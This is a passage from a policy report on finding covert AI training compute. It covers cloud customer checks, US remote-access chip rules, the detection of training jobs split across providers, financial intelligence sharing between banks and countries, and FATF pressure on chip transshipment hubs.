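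Secret research might need even less. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with less than 8 H100e, or around 10^21 operations. This would cost about $700 at the table's prices. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals by organisations already under suspicion, but this payment would fall below even the $3,000 threshold for keeping records of US wire transfers. He considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

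### Who has to identify the customer

American AML rules cover businesses that accept money or cryptocurrency from one person and pass it to another. Someone who rents out a server is paid for their own service, so they generally don't have to identify the customer or file SARs. A marketplace that passes customers' payments to hosts more closely resembles a covered business, but the rules exempt businesses that move money only as part of selling another service. Sanctions law still applies to American hosts, but they can't easily comply if they don't know who their customers are.

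The exchange where a customer buys tokens usually does have AML duties, and it might notice a large purchase of AKT. Such a purchase is better evidence of the customer's plans than a purchase of bitcoin, since AKT's main practical use is renting computers. But many people probably buy AKT as an investment. FinCEN's abandoned plan to collect more details on cross-border payments would also have covered cryptocurrency, Law360 reports.

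In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a separate identity check for cloud computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes similar to those in other industries. The proposal's text, republished by Justia (2024), applies these checks to foreign customers and bases them on a 2021 order by President Trump. The details to collect under that order include the source of payment, such as any cryptocurrency wallet address. Investigators could have used these records to connect a wallet to a name without going through an exchange.

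Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training runs for large models that might help with malicious hacking, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A provider would have had to report if it knew of such a run or was aware of a high probability of one, so it couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately not checking.

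The proposal doesn't seem to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, listed it as not enacted in a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order, the basis for requiring reports on AI training, but his own 2021 order still supported the identity checks. Even if Commerce finished the rule, it is unclear who would have to check identities on a marketplace like Akash, where software matches customers with hosts.

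A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). An established cloud company might report to protect itself, but an anonymous host would have little reason to report a paying customer.

Few other governments seem to require anything similar. The European Union's AI Act makes developers notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, but it doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers. China's cloud companies generally ask for a customer's real name. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train the biggest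 models, but the governor vetoed it.

### Remote access to controlled chips

For years, American export law let Chinese companies rent chips that they couldn't buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

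Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote use of an item if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that it used a procedure that normally requires a two-thirds majority. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, supports the idea but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

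BIS issued a rule in November 2026 without waiting for the bill. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its chip export controls. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) had argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. The new rule partly avoids this problem by controlling the supply of chips to data centres that will provide the access.

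The rule's threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The rule also covers later transfers of the chips and changes in how a data centre uses them. Data centres that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue doing so.

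This seems unlikely to work on a cryptocurrency marketplace. A host with one server is far below the threshold, and a chip supplier can't know that the host will serve a Chinese company if the host doesn't know either. BIS might argue that a marketplace's machines are linked when they work on one job, but hosts that only advertise on the same website don't obviously operate as a unified whole. Serious training is also possible below the threshold. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, 760 H100s would reach the treaty's limit in about 15 days.

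### Detecting a job split between providers

A customer could split one training run between several cloud accounts or companies so that each part looked too small to report. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the splitting of cash deposits, and propose a way to detect it. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
- Those companies can measure each job's computing power, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code.
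- They check who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The third and fourth assumptions would require changes in law or practice. Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies already collect identity details such as names, billing addresses and card data. Collecting these details is a weaker check than finding out who really owns a customer, and a front company could provide all of them. Seferis and Fist also acknowledge that sharing information across borders would require governments to cooperate.

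The method has two stages. In the first, the provider compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and one above only some counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the 2023 reporting level, because a customer might combine several jobs.

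In the second stage, software looks for jobs by the same customer that may be parts of one larger job. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. Inspectors investigate if the combined jobs' total computation or speed is too high. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model.

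They argue that this would catch the main kinds of compute structuring. Dividing a run into consecutive jobs wouldn't hide it, because the software would add the jobs together. A customer could add fake activity to disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation, but the training would still need the same computing power. Jobs running in parallel would still have to exchange data, probably at regular intervals.

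Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real workloads, and they note that public data on cloud jobs doesn't represent frontier training. Their claim about parallel jobs looks weakest. If a 72-billion-parameter run had 100,000 steps and communicated 500 times less than usual, each site would send about 29 terabytes. Over 100 days that is less than 300 gigabytes a day, which would be unremarkable for many businesses, though the pattern might still look odd in a job that otherwise resembled training. Seferis and Fist accept that the method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently, and that many small jobs would be harder to catch than a few big ones.

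The method also requires knowing which jobs belong to the same customer. If eight front companies each rented part of the computing power, the software would need accurate ownership information to add up their jobs. The method is even less suited to marketplaces like Akash, which have many independent hosts instead of a few large companies and don't identify customers who pay from a wallet.

Forcing a secret developer to take three years may not be enough under a treaty either. Seferis and Fist consider that long enough to be effectively safe because the rest of the industry would have overtaken the developer by then. If a treaty had halted everyone else, the developer would still be ahead.

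### Cloud resellers paid by bank transfer

Ordinary cloud companies are probably a much larger gap than cryptocurrency marketplaces. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of 1.03 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) for the computing power that Chinese companies can reach remotely, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Even if Chinese companies rented every chip on a marketplace with 10,000 H100s, that would add only about 1 per cent to the remote total.

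The estimate is uncertain, and it doesn't measure covert computing. Much of the total comes from large, publicly known projects in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk multiplied the known amount to account for undiscovered access, but could only guess at the multiplier. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. It had the least information about the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

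Chips that train a model together need fast links with each other, but the customer can be on another continent. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use this computing power for large-scale training, citing delays in sending data, but that reason isn't very convincing for a large cluster on one site.

A developer could conceal its identity by renting through a reseller, which rents computing power from a cloud company and rents it out again. The cloud company may then know only the reseller. The reseller's bank records names, which the Akash ledger does not, but it has no record of the chips.

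Training with 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s would take about four months and, at the table's prices, cost roughly $18 million a month. The reseller's bank might notice that nearly all of this money came from one customer and soon went out to a cloud company. Passing money on quickly can be a sign of laundering, but it is also how an honest reseller with one big customer does business. To tell the difference, the bank would have to ask who the customer was and learn from the cloud company how many chips the reseller had rented.

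## Sharing financial intelligence between banks and countries

If the law allowed it, a reseller's bank and a cloud company could share what they know in one phone call. The evidence of a hardware purchase is more scattered, because the buyer, the supplier and the shipper often bank in different countries.

Suppose a front company in Malaysia buys $8 million of AI servers from a Taiwanese maker and promises to run them in Malaysia. The money comes from a company in Hong Kong. A week after delivery, the front company pays a Singaporean freight firm to fly the servers to Hong Kong.

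| Bank | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Front company's bank, Malaysia | $8.4 million in from Hong Kong, $8 million out to Taiwan, $40,000 out for freight | The promise to keep the servers in Malaysia |
| Server maker's bank, Taiwan | $8 million from a Malaysian company | The money from Hong Kong and the freight payment |
| Freight firm's bank, Singapore | $40,000 from a Malaysian company | What the firm carried |

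A company promised to keep the servers, but it took money from Hong Kong to buy them and then paid someone to take them there. These facts are suspicious together, but no single bank has enough information to connect them.

### How one country asks another

Each bank reports to its own country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), and the Egmont Group links these FIUs. It began in 1995 as an informal network of 13 FIUs and now has 182 members, which exchange information over a secure online system.

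If the Taiwanese bank reported the sale, Taiwan's FIU could ask Malaysia's where the money came from. Under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which bind its members, the request should describe the case, its link to Malaysia and how Taiwan intends to use the answer. The request should also be narrow, since an Egmont Group (2025) brochure warns against "fishing expeditions". Taiwan couldn't properly ask for a list of every Malaysian company that had bought servers. Malaysia's FIU should then provide whatever information it could obtain if it were investigating the case itself.

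Taiwan's FIU needs Malaysia's consent to pass Malaysia's answer to anyone else. If Taiwan's request names the authorities that will receive the information, Taiwan may assume consent unless Malaysia explicitly refuses. An FIU investigating server purchases should therefore name its country's export-control office in its initial request.

The principles encourage at least an interim reply within 30 business days, or about six weeks. The European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019) found that most EU units replied within a month, and five averaged a week or less. Even a month is slow when one reply leads to another request, as Malaysia's reply would lead to a request to Hong Kong. In the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks.

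FIUs can mark a request as urgent, and many can also suspend a transaction. According to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), 97 of the 139 units that responded to its survey have this power. A suspension could stop a payment for servers if someone alerts the unit before the money moves.

Egmont members sent each other 22,625 requests in 2024, about one for every 1,000 suspicion reports they received. They also made 106,736 spontaneous disclosures, in which an FIU passes on information without being asked. Such disclosures may be more useful for finding covert clusters, because a country can't request information about a purchase it doesn't suspect. But the FIU holding the information must first realise that another country would want it.

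The principles cover money laundering, its predicate offences and terrorist financing. If secretly training a model is legal in Malaysia, Malaysia's FIU could refuse to let Taiwan pass the information on because the matter falls outside Malaysia's anti-money-laundering law.

### Giving banks the names

Authorities can shorten the search by telling banks whom they suspect. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) reports at least 84 standing partnerships between authorities and private firms. Some discuss only general methods, while others share names, which banks check against their own customers and payments.

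One Saudi case in the FATF report resembles a covert hardware purchase. A bank noticed that a company supposedly selling phones and other technology was making international payments to a biochemical company. The bank reported the mismatch through an informal partnership, and the authorities froze the company's assets and prosecuted one person. Other banks then began checking similar businesses more closely. The report gives no details of the suspected crime, so the case shows only that banks can act on this kind of mismatch.

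Britain's partnership, JMLIT+, is part of the National Crime Agency. Its members undergo security vetting, and its working groups are in daily contact. The agency has credited the partnership with supporting more than 950 investigations, which contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of £86 million. That is about £90,000 per investigation, far less than the price of a useful cluster. The totals may include cases that police would have solved without the partnership.

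Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks to let banks share information with each other. Its priorities at launch were misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and proliferation financing. If a customer shows enough warning signs, a bank can ask another bank about that customer, volunteer information, or warn all the participating banks. FATF says a safe harbour protects banks from liability for sharing in good faith.

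COSMIC's priorities are unusually well suited to detecting covert purchases of AI hardware, but there seem to be no public figures on how many front companies it has exposed. The 41 server transactions in Singapore's laundering case allegedly began in May 2024, a month after COSMIC launched, and continued until February 2025. Police haven't said whether the companies used any of the six participating banks or whether COSMIC contributed to the investigation. A front company could also use a bank outside the group.

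Naming suspects to banks also carries risks. A bank might close a suspect's account to protect itself, which would alert the suspect and keep the bank from seeing later payments. Latvia limits the spread of names by telling each bank only about its own customers. In a human-trafficking case, its FIU also ordered banks to monitor the suspects' accounts. Investigators of covert compute purchases could do the same until they found the servers.

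### When banks can talk to each other

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets American banks share suspicions directly with each other and protects them from being sued for it. Both banks must first register with FinCEN, according to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026).

FinCEN made Section 314(b) easier to use in June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains that banks can now share information based on a suspicion of fraud, even if they can't identify any criminal proceeds. If a front company appeared to have lied to an American server maker about the end user, the two companies' banks could arguably discuss the purchase as possible wire fraud, even if the money came from a legal source.

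Section 314(b) generally covers only institutions in the United States, so it wouldn't connect the three banks in the example. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) fills part of this gap. It confirms that the main American AML law generally lets banks share the facts behind a SAR with foreign banks, though they still can't reveal whether they filed one. Those facts include payment details, the customer's owners and line of business, and alerts from monitoring software.

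If the $8 million payment passed through an American correspondent bank, that bank could therefore ask the Malaysian bank what its customer did and why it needed servers. But sharing under the 2025 guidance is voluntary and falls outside the section 314(b) safe harbour. The correspondent would also have to comply with other American privacy laws and any applicable foreign law. A cautious compliance officer might file a SAR without contacting the Malaysian bank.

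### The Iranian procurement campaign

FinCEN's campaign against Iranian procurement is the closest working model for a programme to detect covert compute purchases. Iran's airlines need foreign aircraft parts that they can't buy openly. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues alert on Iran, commercial aviation parts procurement* (2026), front companies in other countries pose as technology, aviation or logistics firms, buy the parts from Western suppliers and export them to Iran. AI chip smugglers have allegedly used a very similar method.

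FinCEN sent banks an alert about these purchases on 8 September 2026, as the Treasury sanctioned 36 entities tied to Iran's aviation sector. Two days later, FinCEN asked whistleblowers for tips and offered possible rewards. On 16 September it brought global banks together to discuss Iran's revenue and procurement networks, Newsroom America reports. The meeting was part of FinCEN Exchange, the agency's programme for briefing banks. An earlier session on Iran, in April 2025, included federal law enforcement agencies and 16 major financial institutions, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions, Law Enforcement, in Washington, D.C*.

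BIS and FinCEN could organise a similar campaign for AI servers. BIS would supply the names of suspected front companies, and banks would look for payments from those companies to server makers and freight firms. Whistleblower rewards might be especially useful, since an anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation.

It is too early to judge the September meeting, and the results of the wider campaign are hard to interpret. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) reports that FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion of potentially Iran-linked activity between January 2025 and August 2026. That is about $735 million a month, close to the $750 million a month it found for 2024. Iran may have moved about as much money as before, or less while banks caught a larger share. FinCEN says the networks' methods stayed fairly consistent,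 so the campaign doesn't seem to have forced them to change much by August.

The largest route, worth about $2.6 billion, ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates. American institutions probably saw these payments while acting as correspondent banks, as they would see many dollar payments for AI servers.

But a compute programme would have a harder target, because a link to an AI developer usually isn't suspicious in itself, the way a link to Iran often is.

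### Comparing records without revealing customers

Privacy law can prevent banks from pooling their records even when they all want to. FATF calls legal uncertainty the most common barrier to sharing. AML Intelligence reports that the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority has set up a working group with the bloc's privacy watchdog to advise partnerships on what they may share. In the Netherlands, five banks built a joint system to monitor business payments but wound it down after the EU tightened its rules on such monitoring in 2024.

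Cryptography offers a partial solution. Suppose the Taiwanese bank has a list of foreign companies that paid server makers, and the Malaysian bank has a list of customers that received large sums from abroad and quickly sent them on. They want to find companies on both lists without revealing the rest. One method, called private set intersection, works like this:

1. Both banks use the same public formula to turn each company's registration number into another number, *h*.
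2. The Taiwanese bank raises each *h* on its list to a secret power, *a*. The Malaysian bank does the same with its own secret power, *b*.
3. They swap the results, and each bank applies its secret power to the other's list.
4. A company on both lists now appears as *h*^(*ab*) on both, because the order of the powers doesn't matter.

The banks do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, which makes it practically impossible to recover the other companies' numbers. The banks can then investigate the matches. The method fails if the buyer uses one company to receive the money and another to pay for the servers.

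Other systems train a shared detection model without moving customer records. Each bank trains the model on its own payments and sends the others only the resulting changes to the model, much like the distributed AI training described earlier. In 2025 the payment network Swift tested this approach with 13 banks. The shared model was twice as good at spotting known fraud as one trained on a single bank's data.

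The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, ran a broader trial called Project Aurora in 2023. It compared banks working alone with banks that analysed payments together using privacy tools. Joint analysis found up to three times as many laundering cases and cut false alerts by up to 80 per cent.

Both trials used artificial payments, and the designers knew which ones were criminal. Real banks would have very few confirmed covert compute purchases to train such software on. Matching lists looks more promising for now because it requires only a sensible choice of whom to put on each list, not examples of past purchases.

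### When the other government is hiding the cluster

None of these methods makes a government share evidence against itself. If Malaysia were secretly building the cluster in the example, asking its FIU for help could make the cluster harder to detect. The request would have to explain the case, so the government would learn which front company Taiwan had discovered and could switch to another.

The Egmont Group made the operational independence of financial intelligence units (FIUs) a core membership requirement in July 2025. This may help when a minister wants to protect a friend's company, but even an independent FIU has to follow its country's secrecy laws. Egmont's principles also let an FIU refuse consent for another FIU to pass on information it has shared, if doing so would be clearly disproportionate to the state's legitimate interests. A government could easily claim that this exception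 covers information about a secret AI project.

A government that merely tolerates a private project might answer requests slowly or leave things out. The requesting country could test this by asking about payments it already had records of. If American correspondent banks had records of 20 payments from the suspect company to server makers and the foreign FIU reported only eight, the reply would be incomplete, though the cause might be poor record-keeping.

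Investigators can also request financial intelligence from the countries where the suppliers, freight firms and correspondent banks are based. But if a state bought domestically made chips in its own currency, there might be no foreign payments to find.

Governments can also threaten banks. During the Iran campaign, FinCEN proposed cutting Banque Misr UAE off from American correspondent accounts, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*. A bank that needs dollars has a strong reason to avoid losing that access, but its government may not change course. Boston 25 News reported that the campaign had so far failed to isolate Iran from its remaining trade partners.

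Political disputes can also close existing channels for sharing information. Egmont suspended Russia's FIU after the invasion of Ukraine, although Egmont's statement on the war, quoted by AMLP Forum, urged FIUs to keep exchanging information about emerging risks. Suspension punishes a country but also gives it less reason to answer questions. A compute agreement between rivals would need a channel that stayed open during such disputes.

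### What a treaty body would need

An international body that checked compliance with an AI treaty couldn't get financial intelligence by joining the Egmont Group, because the group's members are national FIUs. The body would be a third party under the group's principles, so an FIU that received information from another country would need that country's consent before sharing it with the body.

The treaty could require every signatory to give that consent in advance for payments connected with large purchases of AI hardware. Signatories would also have to change their laws so that FIUs could collect and share this information even when the money was clean. The body would need the register of declared clusters. It would also need secure systems and vetted staff, since the principles allow an FIU to refuse information to anyone who can't protect it.

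Governments might be more willing to accept a narrower arrangement. The body could send FIUs the names of companies that had bought servers but declared no cluster, and ask only whether each had received money from abroad. A positive answer would justify a fuller request or an inspection. Because a government could falsely answer no, the body would also need payment data from the suppliers' countries.

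It would also need protection from the countries it investigated. From 2009 a United Nations panel of experts used information from governments and other sources to report on how North Korea evaded sanctions, including through front companies and foreign banks. The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, and in March 2024 Russia, which the panel had been investigating for buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal.

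## FATF standards and pressure on transshipment countries

The UN panel on North Korea ended because one permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) instead puts pressure on governments by publicly listing countries with weak controls. It has no treaty behind it and can't fine anyone, but many governments have rewritten their banking laws to stay off its lists. In theory, it could put the same pressure on countries that let AI servers pass through without checking where they are going.

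### How a country gets onto a list and off it

FATF's 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Its standards consist of 40 Recommendations, which regional partner bodies apply in most of the rest of the world. About every six years, assessors from other countries carry out a "mutual evaluation" of each country. They grade its laws against each Recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and how well its system works in practice on 11 measures.

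Bad grades lead to a closer review. Under FATF's procedures, as they stood before an amendment in June 2026, any one of these results is enough:

- one of the two lowest grades on 15 or more Recommendations;
- one of the two lowest grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which include customer checks and suspicion reports;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 measures, with at least two of them low;
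- low effectiveness on at least six measures.

Reviewers give priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in cash and bank deposits. A country under review normally has a year to fix the problems. If it doesn't, but its government makes a high-level commitment to an action plan with deadlines, FATF puts it under "increased monitoring" (the grey list). If the government refuses to commit or falls too far behind, FATF can ask for stricter bank checks on business with that country, and then for countermeasures. The black list of countries subject to these measures contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), and Myanmar faces only the stricter checks.

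To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and host a team of at least five reviewers, usually for about two days. FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October 2026, after two to four years on the list. Adding a country is also slow. FATF listed Iraq in June 2026, 19 months after a regional partner body adopted the country's evaluation. A developer with 10,000 H100s could finish several large training runs in 19 months, so FATF can do little about a particular cluster and could only change how a hub country behaves before the next buyer arrives.

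A country can be listed faster, without an observation year, if a member nominates it. Any member can do this if it has direct evidence of a serious problem, such as a consistent failure to cooperate with other governments. The United States could nominate a transshipment hub that ignored its requests for financial information. But the requests would have to concern money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing, and a covert compute purchase may not involve any of these.

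### What the standards cover

FATF defines proliferation financing narrowly. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has named in connection with North Korea's and Iran's weapons of mass destruction programmes. Since 2020, Recommendation 1 has also required countries and banks to assess their proliferation-financing risk, defined as only the risk that someone will breach or evade those sanctions. A Malaysian reseller that breaks American chip controls for a Chinese AI company therefore falls outside both requirements, unless one of the parties is under UN sanctions.

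The duty to report suspicions doesn't fill the gap, because Recommendation 20 covers only money that may be the proceeds of crime or connected with terrorism. National laws can go further, as the American rule on unexplained transactions does, but a country can meet the FATF standard without requiring any report on servers bought with clean money.

Recommendation 3 is more promising. Under it, countries should make all serious crimes predicate offences for money laundering, including fraud and smuggling. Countries that define serious crimes by their penalties must include any offence with a maximum sentence of more than a year in prison. So if Malaysia makes it a serious crime to export AI chips without a Malaysian permit, Malaysian banks should report suspected proceeds of that crime under FATF's existing standards. The hub's own law matters because FATF only requires a country to treat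 a crime committed abroad as a predicate offence if the same conduct would have been one at home.

### Who would have to agree to an amendment

FATF could widen its definition of proliferation financing to include AI compute, or add breaches of compute rules to the crimes in Recommendation 3. Either change would need consensus in its plenary, and both the United States and China are members. Russia has no say while it remains suspended, as FATF (2026) confirmed after its June plenary. Alternatively, the Security Council could sanction a covert AI programme, and Recommendation 7 could then cover those sanctions, but Russia and China can each veto Council sanctions.

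China has no reason to accept an amendment that enforces American export controls, because China would have to make its banks report purchases that are legal there. FATF has also had trouble getting China to apply the existing rules. FATF's 2019 evaluation gave China the lowest grade for effectiveness in preventing proliferation financing.

The prospects for a FATF standard on AI compute would be much better if the United States and China had already signed a compute treaty. FATF can fairly easily turn an existing agreement into duties for banks, but it is a poor place to negotiate a new one. Its most recent amendment, in June 2026, changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions on terrorists don't block humanitarian aid. This brought the standard into line with two UN resolutions that both countries had already voted for.

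### How much a grey-listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study by two economists at the International Monetary Fund, provides the best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, it estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways, so the study used a machine-learning method to choose which of many other influences to control for.

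For Malaysia, whose GDP was about $420 billion in 2024, that would be a loss of roughly $32 billion a year. The unexplained gap in its server trade with China totaled about a tenth of that amount over two years. If the estimate is right, the threat of a listing would matter far more to the government than anything the country earns from smuggled chips.

But the estimate is probably too high for a country like Malaysia. A government in crisis may lose investors and fail its evaluation at the same time, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effects of the crisis from those of being listed. Other research has found less damage. Using data from the payment network Swift, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) estimated that listed countries received up to 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent didn't change. De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023) found the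 economic effects smaller and less consistent than the IMF figure suggests.

The Swift result also suggests that a listing would do little to obstruct the purchase itself, because a front company in a hub pays the server maker with an outgoing transfer, and outgoing transfers didn't fall. The hidden buyer's transfer to the front company might receive more scrutiny.

FATF does not ask for stricter checks on grey-listed countries. In its June statement, FATF (2026) said its standards do not envisage "cutting-off entire classes of customers". Grey-listing is costly because banks and investors treat the list as a warning anyway, so the cost to a country depends on how much those firms want its business.

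### What changed in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was under increased monitoring from March 2022 to February 2024. Its GDP was about $510 billion in 2022, so the IMF average would imply a loss of almost $39 billion a year, including about $15 billion of foreign direct investment. Instead, direct investment rose about 10 per cent in 2022 to a record $23 billion and passed $30 billion in 2023, according to UN figures. High oil prices and money leaving Russia helped, so investment might have risen faster without the listing, but it is hard to find a loss of that size in the figures.

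The government still treated the listing as urgent. It had already created a central office to coordinate reforms, and regulators' fines for breaches of AML rules rose from 76 million dirhams in 2022 to 249 million (about $68 million) in the first ten months of 2023. These fines show that the response went beyond new paperwork, but fining a bank or gold dealer for poor controls is easier than convicting a launderer, and a government that wants to leave the list has a strong incentive to produce results that reviewers can count.

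Two months after FATF removed the UAE from its grey list, the European Parliament blocked a plan to take the country off the EU's own high-risk list, partly because of evidence that people were using the UAE to evade sanctions on Russia. The EU removed the country in 2025. The largest route in FinCEN's latest analysis of Iranian shadow banking ended at banks in the UAE, and the payments took place after the country left the grey list.

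FATF's action plan for the UAE dealt with the evasion of UN sanctions and didn't require the country to enforce American or European ones. The reforms seem to have improved the areas FATF measured and left much of the rest unchanged, which would currently include the enforcement of chip controls.

Research on other countries also shows that laws change faster than results. Morse (2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Seizing servers at an airport, for example, requires trained officers and a government willing to upset the country's customers.

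### The hubs and their own rules

FATF's lists match the chip routes poorly, as the table shows. It combines the June 2026 list with the October removals.

| Place | Part in the chip cases | FATF list | Latest evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Transit point in several cases | None | Adopted October 2025 |
| Singapore | Aperia and Megaspeed | None | Adopted February 2026 |
| Thailand | Planned route in the Maryland case | None | 2017 |
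| Indonesia | Megaspeed affiliate | None | 2023 |
| UAE | None in the cases above | None since February 2024 | 2020 |
| Vietnam | Shipments that C4ADS traced | Grey | 2022 |
| British Virgin Islands | Home of Megaspeed's former owner | Grey | 2024 |

Vietnam has been on the grey list since 2023, and Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that FATF had put it on notice for slow reform. That pressure concerns Vietnam's general AML system, not chips. The grey-listing of the British Virgin Islands may be more useful for finding covert buyers, since better ownership records there would make it easier to learn who is behind a company like Huang Le Limited.

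Malaysia was one of the first two members evaluated in the new round (FATF, 2025), and FATF adopted Singapore's report four months later (FATF, 2026). On a six-year cycle, neither would have another full evaluation until the early 2030s. Even if FATF added compute to its standards next year, it might not grade the two most important hubs on it before then. A country with weaker grades could be assessed sooner, because it is placed under enhanced follow-up, closer monitoring that includes checks against any standards that have changed.

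Transshipment hubs' own export rules vary. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, and traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Malaysian customs officers have used the rule to seize servers.

Singapore's government has said that it isn't legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it won't tolerate companies using deception to evade them. This explains why its prosecutors charged the Aperia officers with fraud. Singapore is also an unusually good place to look for payments, because most of the hardware billed there is shipped elsewhere, and its banks could see many purchases that its customs officers don't. Fortune reported in March 2025 that customers using Singapore as a billing location generated about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to the country generated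 only 1 to 2 per cent.

In May 2025, as part of a deal to build large data centres, the UAE promised the United States that it would protect American technology from diversion. Thailand has a 2019 law on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction, but a server bought to train a commercial model would not obviously fall under it.

### The American alternative

Without waiting for FATF, the United States imposed its November licence requirement directly on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exemption for buyers with American headquarters applies only if the exporter reports the sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries. One of these groups includes the UAE.

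Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this in May. The requirement works only if the exporter knows who the buyer really is, which a front company hides. The new rule requires a licence based on the destination alone, so officials can examine the sale before the servers leave. A smuggler can still lie on the application or declare a different destination.

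The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status under American export law. It can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, without other governments' agreement or an observation year.

New export controls can be slow to arrive. SemiMedia's *US mulls AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* (2025) described a draft 16 months before the final rule. But once officials had decided, the rule took effect three days after they filed it for publication, and the public could comment only afterwards.

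The main weakness of the American approach is that other countries can't easily tell how to satisfy it. FATF publishes its criteria, grades and action plans, whereas the new US rule refers only to a higher risk of diversion. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) points out that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list. The article suggests that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre.

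Politics also affects the timing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule came out as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, while the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling. The department had loosened its policy in January and begun considering some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. If FATF's standards referred to American chip controls, banks in 200 countries would have to follow each of these changes.

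### Whether FATF is worth using

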